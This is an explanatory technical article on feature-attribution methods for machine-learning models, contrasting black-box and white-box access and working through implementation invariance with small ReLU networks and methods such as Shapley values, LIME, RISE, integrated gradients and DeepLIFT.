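# Black-Box and White-Box Explanation Methods and Implementation Invariance

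## What explanation methods see of a model, and when two models count as the same

An explanation method works out how much each part of a machine-learning model's input contributed to one of its predictions. For a photograph that an image classifier labels "reflex camera", the result is usually a heatmap over the pixels. For a loan application, it may be one number for income and another for debt. A black-box method only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, while a white-box method also reads numbers inside the model, such as its weights.

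Two models can differ in those internal numbers and still give the same output for every input. Some explanation methods can nevertheless explain two such models differently. A method that always gives both the same explanation has implementation invariance, also called implementation independence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, three researchers at Google, introduced the idea in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), and a year later they made it an axiom that every method of this kind should satisfy.

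### A function and a program

There are two ways to describe a model. The first is as a function F that assigns an output to every input. The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, which might be pixel intensities or entries on a form. The output F(x) is a single number. For a classifier with many classes, it is the score of the class under discussion. This description leaves out how the model computes the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from this definition and allows F to be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or anything else.

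As a program, the model is one specific way to compute F. A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's output is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, even though the weights are fixed after training.

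A toy loan model shows the difference. Let x₁ stand for income and x₂ for debt, in suitable units, and let the score be

F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.

One program computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 in a single step. Another first computes two intermediate values, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and then outputs 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, which expands to the same formula. For an applicant with x = (2, 1), both programs return 5, but only the two-step program also produces the activations h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2.

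### Attribution, baseline and gradient

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Measuring that contribution requires a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. Sundararajan et al. therefore define attributions relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For images, they suggest a black image.

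If the baseline for the loan model is (0, 0), the score there is 1, and the attributions must add up to the rise from 1 to 5. Income contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and debt contributes −2 × 1 = −2, for a total of 4. If the baseline is instead an average applicant at (1, 1), whose score is 2, income contributes 3 and debt contributes nothing, because this applicant's debt is average. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the score relative to different baselines. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros input, the population mean, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image among the common baselines.

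The coefficients 3 and −2 are also the model's gradient, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Software for neural networks computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from calculus one layer at a time, starting at the output. In the two-step loan program, the output changes at rate 2 with h₁ and at rate 1 with h₂. Both h₁ and h₂ change at rate 1 with income, so the output changes with income at rate 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Only h₁ depends on debt, at rate −1, so the output changes with debt at rate 2 × (−1) = −2.

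For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, and multiplying it by each feature's distance from the baseline accounts for the full difference between the model's score and its baseline score. This can fail for networks with ReLUs, where the gradient can change with the input. The 2017 paper gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times distance gives the only feature no credit, even though changing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

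The same thing happens in large networks. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues tested a 22-layer image classifier that labeled a photo as a reflex camera with 99.4 percent confidence. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, confidence rose to 99.7 percent. Flat spots like these are one reason researchers have designed so many alternatives to the plain gradient. The alternatives differ in how much of the program they use.

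### What an outsider can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run them through a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and allows further training. *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, from the documentation of the image-explanation package xaitk-saliency, describes a standard explanation method for each kind of access. RISE, a black-box method, hides random patches of an image up to 8,000 times and records how the model's scores change. Grad-CAM, a white-box method, uses the activations of a layer inside the network and typically needs only one run.

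Real systems fall at various points between these two extremes. The most restrictive interface returns only a label, such as "approve" or "decline". Most small changes to an application don't affect the label, so an outsider mainly learns where it flips.

Other interfaces return probabilities. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of candidates, and some companies let users see the probabilities of the top few. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced such a feature for Google's Gemini models in July 2025, saying "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." This is an overstatement because the probabilities are still outputs, although they do show which other tokens the model nearly chose. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Google dropped the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI's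 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 candidates per token, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five and only in some configurations. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned any. Users who can't see the probabilities can still estimate them by asking the same question many times, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that this is less efficient.

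An outsider who can download a model's weights has nearly the same access to the model itself as its developer. Anyone with the weights can compute the model's probabilities, activations and gradients, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights strictly above access to probabilities. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any calculation on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters.

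Many authors call access between black-box and white-box "grey-box", but they disagree about what it includes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts token probabilities and some internal activations as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has server logs and prompts but no model internals. A simpler distinction is enough for explanation methods. A method is black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, even if the outputs are detailed probabilities, and white-box if it reads gradients, activations or weights.

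### When two models are the same

Two models F and G are functionally equivalent if

F(x) = G(x) for all x.

"All" means every possible input, including ones that no user would ever send. The two loan programs meet this definition, but the definition depends on which output F stands for. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a score above zero. Doubling every score changes no decision, so a model that computes 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 2 is equivalent to the original if F is the decision, but not if F is the score, where its gradient is twice as large. Similarly, the usual formula for turning raw class scores into probabilities gives the same result when every raw score goes up by the same amount, so two classifiers can agree on all probabilities and still have different raw scores.

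Equivalent networks are easy to make. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. Reordering the hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the output. If the units are ReLUs, multiplying the weights going into a unit by any positive α and dividing the weights coming out by α also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). For example, 2·ReLU(3x) and 1·ReLU(6x) are the same function. At x = 1 both give 6, though the hidden activation is 3 in the first network and 6 in the second.

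A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings, and each unit also has its own scaling factor. The two networks can also differ in size. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists ways to add units without changing the function, such as copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or inserting a unit with any incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU allow only reorderings and sign flips, under known conditions, while ReLU networks can have further symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling.

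Now let A be an attribution method, and write A(F, x) for the scores it gives the features of input x under model F. The method is implementation invariant if

F(x) = G(x) for all x implies A(F, x) = A(G, x) for all x.

A test of implementation invariance must use the same baseline and settings for both models. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which introduces a method with more settings than most, states this requirement explicitly. The loan applicant's two attributions, (6, −2) and (3, 0), came from different baselines, so the difference between them is not evidence against implementation invariance.

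If A takes as its argument a function, rather than the program that computes it, then A must return the same result for F and G because they are the same function, and the condition holds automatically. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes this about its own formulation. Invariance constrains A only if A may take the program as its argument, as software that works through a network layer by layer does.

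### From a remark to an axiom

The 2016 paper discusses implementation invariance in one short passage, headed "Attributions are independent of network implementation". The passage says that attribution should ideally depend only on what a network computes, and a footnote defines functional equivalence. The paper was mainly about flat gradients and a way around them, and it named ease of implementation as its method's primary advantage over other methods.

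By 2017 implementation invariance had become one of two axioms. The other, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient fails this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not trust experiments to settle which method was better. An obvious test is to delete the pixels a method ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls, but the altered image looks like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The researchers could not find a test that reliably separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the effects of the test itself.

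"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives two arguments for implementation invariance. The first is that to attribute an output is to divide the credit or blame for it among the inputs, and that definition doesn't mention how the model is built. The second is that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs to represent a given function, so two different settings of the weights may give the same function. Training starts from random weights and might end at either setting, so an explanation that changed with the setting would partly reflect the random starting weights.

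The reordering and rescaling tricks make the first half of the training argument stronger than it needs to be, since they give every ReLU network with a hidden layer infinitely many equivalents with different weights. The second half is more of an idealisation, because real training runs from different starting points end up with functions that are only similar, and with weights that are far apart, as *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes. This complicates attempts to measure implementation invariance. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes one group that tested for it by retraining a model from random starting points and checking how far the important features overlapped. Poor overlap could mean that the method is at fault, or that the retrained models compute different functions, a case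 the definition doesn't cover.

Later authors have mostly accepted the axiom. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends it by arguing that explanations might otherwise encode unimportant details of a model's structure. Those details may not always be unimportant, particularly to someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer.

### Access and invariance are separate questions

Access concerns what a method has to read, and invariance concerns whether its result can change when the function does not. A method that works only from outputs is invariant because it cannot tell equivalent models apart, but an invariant method may still read a model's internals. Backpropagation through the two-step loan program used its internal weights to get (3, −2). Someone without access to those weights can get the same 3 by raising income from 2 to 2.1, watching the score go from 5 to 5.3, and dividing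 0.3 by 0.1. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) uses this principle to estimate gradient-like scores for deep networks from queries alone. The vocabulary was also unsettled from the start. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues counted their own gradient-based technique among the "black-box" ones and called its competitor DeepLIFT "whitebox".

A cruder white-box method, by contrast, scores each feature by adding up the sizes of its first-layer weights. In the one-step loan program, income scores 3 and debt scores 2. In the two-step program, income has two weights of size 1 and debt has one, so the scores change to 2 and 1 even though the function is the same. Nobody would propose this method for serious use, but *Explaining Explanations* criticises a published method for finding interactions between features on much the same ground, that it looks at a network's first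 layer. So when two calculations have the same access to the same weights, one can be implementation invariant and the other not, and the cases below show which properties of a calculation make the difference.

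## Explaining a small function from its outputs alone

Consider the function

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

When x₁ and x₂ are not negative, F equals max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂). The output never decreases as x₁ rises and never increases as x₂ rises. Many different networks compute F, and the analysis below is the same whichever one is queried.

The task is to explain the output at the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Each feature can either keep its value or take its baseline value, which makes four possible queries:

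| Features kept | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (3, 1) | 1 |
| Only x₁ | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Only x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods work from a table of this kind. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which output it records, and how it turns the recorded outputs into an explanation. For images, removing a feature can mean painting it black or grey, blurring it, or filling the gap with pixels from a generative model. In this example, every method replaces features with zeros and records F itself, so the methods differ only in how they summarise the four outputs.

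### Occlusion

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the drop in output.

- x₁: F(3, 1) − F(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1
- x₂: F(3, 1) − F(3, 0) = 1 − 2 = −1

The scores (1, −1) have the right signs, but they add up to 0, while the output rose by 1 from baseline to input. The gap arises because occlusion measured the effect of x₁ with x₂ present, whereas x₁ on its own raises the output by 2.

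On photographs, the usual procedure is to slide a grey patch across the image and record the drop in the output at each position. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the size of the patch strongly affects the result. In their example, the heatmap focused on the main subject only with the larger patches. Occlusion can also miss redundant features. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

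### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The calculation starts at the baseline, adds the features one by one in some order, and credits each feature with the change in output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

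If x₁ is added first, the output goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. If x₂ is added first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 1. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, which add up to 1, the change in output from baseline to input. Shapley values always add up to this change because every order starts at the baseline output and ends at the output for the full input.

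For d features, let v(S) be the output when the model sees only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets, so each additional feature doubles the work. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible above 20 features, where a single explanation already takes 1,048,576 outputs.

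KernelSHAP obtains the same values by fitting a linear formula,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it removes it. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, and a mask that keeps k of the d features has weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]. Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite for the mask that keeps everything and the mask that keeps nothing, so the formula has to match those two outputs exactly.

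For F, this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The other two masks have equal weight, so the regression minimises (2 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)². Substituting φ₂ = 1 − φ₁ gives φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = −0.5, the same as before. The regression's advantage is that it can also run on a sample of the masks when there are too many to try them all.

### LIME

LIME also fits a linear formula to the outputs for masked inputs, but it lets the user choose how much weight each masked input gets. Users usually give more weight to masked inputs that are closer to the original. Many also add a penalty that pushes small scores to zero, so that the explanation includes only a few features.

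The simplest version has equal weights and no penalty. When it uses all four masks, each feature's score is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it.

- x₁: (1 + 2)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1.5
- x₂: (1 + 0)/2 − (2 + 0)/2 = −0.5

These match the Shapley values only because there are two features. Covert and colleagues explain that, in general, equal weights produce Banzhaf values, which follow a different rule from game theory. Consider the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The output is 1 if the mask keeps all three features and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to only three quarters of the output.

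Even for F, the LIME scores depend on the weights. Halving the weight of the mask that removes both features changes the scores from (1.5, −0.5) to (1.4, −0.6). Dropping that mask gives the occlusion scores, (1, −1). Covert and colleagues proved that, for any number of features, LIME without a penalty becomes occlusion if only the full input and the inputs missing one feature have nonzero weight. With the KernelSHAP weights, the same method gives Shapley values.

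### RISE, Sobol and HSIC

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) define a pixel's importance as the average output over random masks that keep it. If each feature of F is kept half the time, all four masks are equally likely.

- x₁: (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5
- x₂: (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

RISE gives x₂ a positive score of 0.5, even though x₂'s only effect is to lower the output from 2 to 1. This happens because RISE averages the output over masks that keep the feature but doesn't subtract the average over masks that remove it. Without x₂ the average output is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and subtracting this from 0.5 would give −0.5, the Banzhaf value. For a classifier whose outputs are probabilities, a RISE score can never be negative.

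If F had a third feature with no effect on its output, that feature would get a RISE score of 0.75, the average of all four outputs, rather than zero, and would rank above x₂. When masks keep each feature half the time, subtracting the average output from each RISE score and doubling the result gives the Banzhaf values: 2 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 1.5 for x₁ and 2 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.5 for x₂. A RISE heatmap therefore ranks the features in the same order as equal-weight LIME, but its zero point is different.

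On real images, RISE masks regions rather than single pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. This avoids sharp edges, which could themselves affect the classifier, and reduces the number of possible masks.

Sobol attribution and HSIC attribution also use random masks, but they measure how strongly the output varies with each part of the mask. A common form of Sobol attribution gives each feature its share of the output's variance, including variance it causes jointly with other features. For the four masks of F, the shares are about 0.91 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂, which add up to more than 1 because the joint variance is counted for both features. HSIC attribution measures the statistical dependence between a region's mask and the output, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.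 Neither method shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

### Why equivalent models get the same scores

Let F and G be any two functionally equivalent models. A black-box method starts with an input, a baseline, its settings and possibly a list of random numbers. Its first query q₁ depends only on these, so it is the same for both models, and F(q₁) = G(q₁). The second query may also depend on the first output, but that output is the same for both models, so the second query is too. By the same argument, all later queries and outputs match. The method therefore calculates its scores from identical numbers, so A(F, x) = A(G, x).

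This proof covers all the methods above, as well as searches that choose each query based on earlier outputs and procedures that estimate gradients from outputs. F and G only have to agree on the inputs the method queries, but these can include masked inputs that look nothing like real data.

The proof assumes that everything except the model stays the same, including which output the model exposes. Suppose an interface reveals only whether F is above zero. The four answers, in table order, become yes, yes, no and no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, occlusion and Shapley values both now give (1, 0), and x₂ appears irrelevant. Two copies of F would therefore get different explanations if one exposed its score and the other only its decision. A language model that samples its answers raises a similar problem, so either the method must use the model's probabilities or the random sampling choices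 must also match.

Matching the baseline and settings can take care. KernelSHAP often replaces missing features with values from a set of background examples and averages the results. Both runs then need the same examples. LIME usually divides an image into regions before masking them, so both runs need the same regions. Methods that draw random masks need the same seed in both runs.

Rounding can also make explanations differ, because two programs for the same function may round their intermediate results differently. If the outputs differ by at most ε on every query, occlusion scores and exact Shapley values differ by at most 2ε, since each is either a difference between two outputs or a weighted average of such differences. A method that repeatedly picks the best region has no such guarantee. When two regions are nearly tied, a tiny difference in outputs can change which one it picks,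 and the later queries then differ too.

Readers cannot always tell from a method's name whether it is black-box. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values quickly for models built from decision trees. Covert and colleagues describe a version that handles a missing feature by following both branches at every split on that feature, weighting each branch by the share of the data that went down it. This version uses the tree's structure, so it can violate implementation invariance.

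For example, suppose a function returns 1 if two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, and 0 otherwise. One decision tree computes it by checking x₁ first, and another by checking x₂ first. Of ten training examples, four are (1, 1), four are (0, 0), one is (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the tree that starts with x₁ yields 0.4 with both features missing, 0.8 with only x₁ known, 0.5 with only x₂ known and 1 with both known. The resulting TreeSHAP scores are 0.45 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. The other tree gives 0.15 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, although the two trees agree on every input. Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP as implementation invariant without qualification, which is correct for the version that fills in missing features from a fixed reference dataset but not for the version used here.

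### Invariant methods can disagree with each other

Implementation invariance concerns one method applied to two models. It places no limit on how far two methods can differ on the same model:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| RISE | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

All of these scores come from the same four outputs, with no sampling or rounding. They differ because two numbers cannot describe everything F does at this input. In particular, no two scores can correctly predict the effect of removing every set of features. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, so x₁ would need a score of 1. Removing x₂ raises it by 1, so x₂ would need a score of −1. Removing both lowers it by 1, so the scores would have to add up to 1, but they add up to 0.

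Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this result for occlusion and four gradient-based methods. These methods predict the effect of every possible removal only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They also removed random sets of features from the inputs of image and text classifiers, and compared the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. In every experiment, the match for occlusion got worse as the sets grew.

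The choice of method therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the output would have been without x₂ should use occlusion, whose score of −1 correctly implies an output of 2. Dividing the output's whole rise above the baseline between the features requires a method whose scores add up to that rise, such as Shapley values.

The methods also perform differently on real classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues compared several using the pixel-deletion test that Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted. The test plots the predicted class's probability as pixels are removed, and a smaller area under the curve is better. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the area was 0.108 with RISE, 0.122 with LIME and 0.142 with a sliding patch. RISE did best, but the test resembles RISE, since both set pixels to a constant value and record the output.

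### Sampling noise

A photograph has too many possible masks to try, so most methods draw a random sample of them. The resulting scores vary from run to run even when the model does not change.

In RISE, a random mask that keeps a feature contributes the model's output divided by the probability of keeping that feature, and a mask that removes the feature contributes zero. For x₁ in F, the four equally likely contributions are 0, 0, 2 and 4. Their average is 1.5, the correct score, and their standard deviation is about 1.66. The average of N random masks has a standard deviation of 1.66/√N, so making this variation ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries. The standard deviation is about 0.17 for 100 masks and 0.017 for 10,000.

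The same rule applies to Shapley values estimated from random orders. A single order gives x₁ a credit of either 2 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the credits from 100 orders reduces the standard deviation to 0.05.

Noise can look like a failure of implementation invariance. If a researcher uses different random seeds to explain two equivalent models, the results will usually differ, and the difference is informative only if it is larger than the variation between runs on one model. With the same seed, the two explanations are identical, but both can be inaccurate.

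Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times, and its deletion score for ResNet50, averaged over many images, varied by only 0.0005, but single heatmaps are less stable. The researchers report that some of their maps were noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

### The cost in model calls

Explaining F took four queries, but explaining a model's output on a real image usually takes hundreds or thousands. The table gives the typical number of queries for one explanation. Entries that mention pixels or patches are for a 224 × 224 pixel image.

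| Method | Setting | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One pixel at a time | 50,177 |
| Occlusion | 64 × 64 patch, moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 |
| Exact Shapley values | 20 regions | 1,048,576 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 64 regions, 100 random orders | 6,302 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 masks, 100 background examples | 100,000 |
| LIME | 1,000 masks | 1,000 |
| RISE | VGG16 classifier | 4,000 |
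| RISE | ResNet50 classifier | 8,000 |
| Greedy search | 64 regions | about 4,080 |
| PhaseWin search | 64 regions | about 1,500–1,900 |

The patch, LIME and RISE settings come from Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison. KernelSHAP needs many calls in this example because it runs every mask with every background example. With a single baseline, the same 1,000 masks would take 1,000 calls.

The figures for the two searches come from *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Greedy search starts with a blank image and tries adding each region in turn. It keeps the region that raises the score most, then repeats this with the remaining regions to produce a ranking. PhaseWin uses fewer trials, but its ranking is somewhat worse.

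Gu and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images. For each image and question, greedy search took about 4,100 to 4,250 calls, and PhaseWin took about 1,500 to 2,200.

For a prompt of 500 tokens, removing one token at a time takes 501 calls, each of which processes almost the whole prompt. If the prompt is divided into 20 sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes only 21 calls, but computing exact Shapley values for the sentences still takes more than a million calls.

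White-box methods often need only one forward and one backward pass, though they can use more memory. Gu and colleagues compared several methods for finding the parts of an image that could correct a model's wrong answer. On the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL, their black-box method TRACE took 15.8 seconds per case and used 7.2 gigabytes of memory. IGOS++, which uses gradients, took 22 seconds and used 35.2 gigabytes, or 18.4 gigabytes after the researchers optimised it. However, TRACE returned a single set of regions, while IGOS++ returned a full ranking.

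Black-box methods also work on a wider range of models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. Seven were variants of the vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The black-box methods occlusion, RISE and LIME could run on all eight classifiers. Two methods that use the network's attention values worked on only one of the transformers, because the other six lacked the kind of attention table these methods need.

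## Two ReLU networks that compute that function

The function F comes from a counterexample that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017. They wrote it as two different networks and reported that two popular white-box methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), explain them differently. The networks are

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

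Both networks have one hidden unit for each feature and an output unit that subtracts the second activation from the first. They differ only in where they subtract 1. f does so at the output unit, while g subtracts it from x₁ before applying the hidden ReLU.

The networks f and g are equivalent. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the two output units receive the same sum. If x₁ is below 1, both networks output 0. In f, ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative, and subtracting ReLU(x₂) cannot raise it. In g, ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0, so the output unit receives −ReLU(x₂), which is never positive.

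The values inside the networks are not the same, however:

| Value | f at (0, 0) | g at (0, 0) | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum entering x₁'s hidden unit | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Activation of x₁'s hidden unit | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Activation of x₂'s hidden unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum entering the output unit | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the baseline, the output unit receives −1 in f and 0 in g. The last ReLU turns both into 0, so no query can reveal the difference, but a method that reads the values before that ReLU can detect it.

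### Gradients and integrated gradients

At (3, 1), every ReLU in both networks receives a positive input, so its slope is 1. Multiplying the weights and slopes back from the output gives a gradient of (1, −1) for both f and g.

The two had to agree because a derivative is the limit of a change in output divided by a change in input, so it depends only on the function. Backpropagation computes this derivative by applying the chain rule through the hidden units, and the answer is the same whichever hidden units the network has. The exceptions are kinks, such as where a ReLU receives exactly 0. The derivative may not exist there, and software has to pick a value.

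Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which gives (3, −1) for both networks. These scores add up to 2, but the output is 1. The difference is the constant 1 that both networks subtract, which this method doesn't assign to any feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance each feature travels:

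IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For F, the points on the line are (3t, t), and the output is max(0, 2t − 1). The gradient is (0, 0) in the first half of the line, where the output stays at 0, and (1, −1) in the second half. The average gradient is therefore (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the distances 3 and 1 gives (1.5, −0.5).

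The scores add up to 1, which is how much the output rises from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness, and it holds because adding up a function's small changes along a line gives its total change.

The Shapley values at this input are also (1.5, −0.5), but they usually differ from the integrated gradients values. At (5, 1), for example, integrated gradients gives (3.75, −0.75) and the Shapley values are (3.5, −0.5).

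On a real network, software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 25 points, 13 fall in the second half of the line for F, so the scores are (1.56, −0.52), which add up to 1.04. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is too far off. The approximation error does not affect invariance, because f and g have the same gradients at the same 25 points.

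### Guided backpropagation

On the backward pass, ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through a ReLU if that ReLU was active on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive.

In both f and g, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. A signal of 1 passes through the output unit in each network. The weight to x₁'s hidden unit is 1, so the signal stays positive and reaches x₁ unchanged. The weight to x₂'s hidden unit is −1, so the signal turns negative and the ReLU blocks it.

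Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero at this input and every other, even though raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. This is a serious error and violates the sensitivity axiom. The method produces sharp heatmaps, but Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, cite a proof that it essentially reconstructs part of the input, which has little to do with the network's decision.

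Guided backpropagation gives f and g the same scores, but agreement on one pair of networks proves very little about implementation invariance. Two programs that compute −x show that the method is not invariant. One computes −x directly, without any ReLU, and guided backpropagation returns the ordinary gradient, −1. The other computes it as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). At x = 1, only the second ReLU is active, and the signal reaching it is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks this signal because it is negative, and returns 0.

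Sundararajan and colleagues made two correct criticisms of guided backpropagation. Their 2016 paper included it in a figure of methods that gave two equivalent networks different scores for the input (1, 1). Their 2017 paper instead criticised it for ignoring x₂.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, gets around flat regions by comparing each unit's values at the input and at the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with a ratio, the change in the unit's activation divided by the change in the sum entering it. (A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately.)

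The table of internal values supplies everything the Rescale rule needs. In f:

- The two hidden units have ratios 3/3 = 1 and 1/1 = 1.
- The sum entering the output unit rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2.
- x₁ scores 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5, and x₂ scores 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5.

In g:

- The sum entering x₁'s hidden unit rises from −1 to 2 while its activation rises from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. The ratio for x₂'s hidden unit is still 1.
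- The output unit's sum and its output both rise from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1.
- x₁ scores 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and x₂ scores 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1.

Both sets of scores add up to 1, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness on both networks. A user could not tell from the sums that the scores differ.

The gap can be much larger than it is at (3, 1). When x₂ and F are both positive, DeepLIFT gives (x₁ − 1, −x₂) for g. For f, it multiplies x₁ and −x₂ by 1 − 1/(x₁ − x₂), which gives the same scores as integrated gradients.

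| Input | Output | DeepLIFT on f | DeepLIFT on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1) | 9 | (9.9, −0.9) | (10, −1) |
| (3, 1) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| (2.1, 1) | 0.1 | (0.19, −0.09) | (1.1, −1) |

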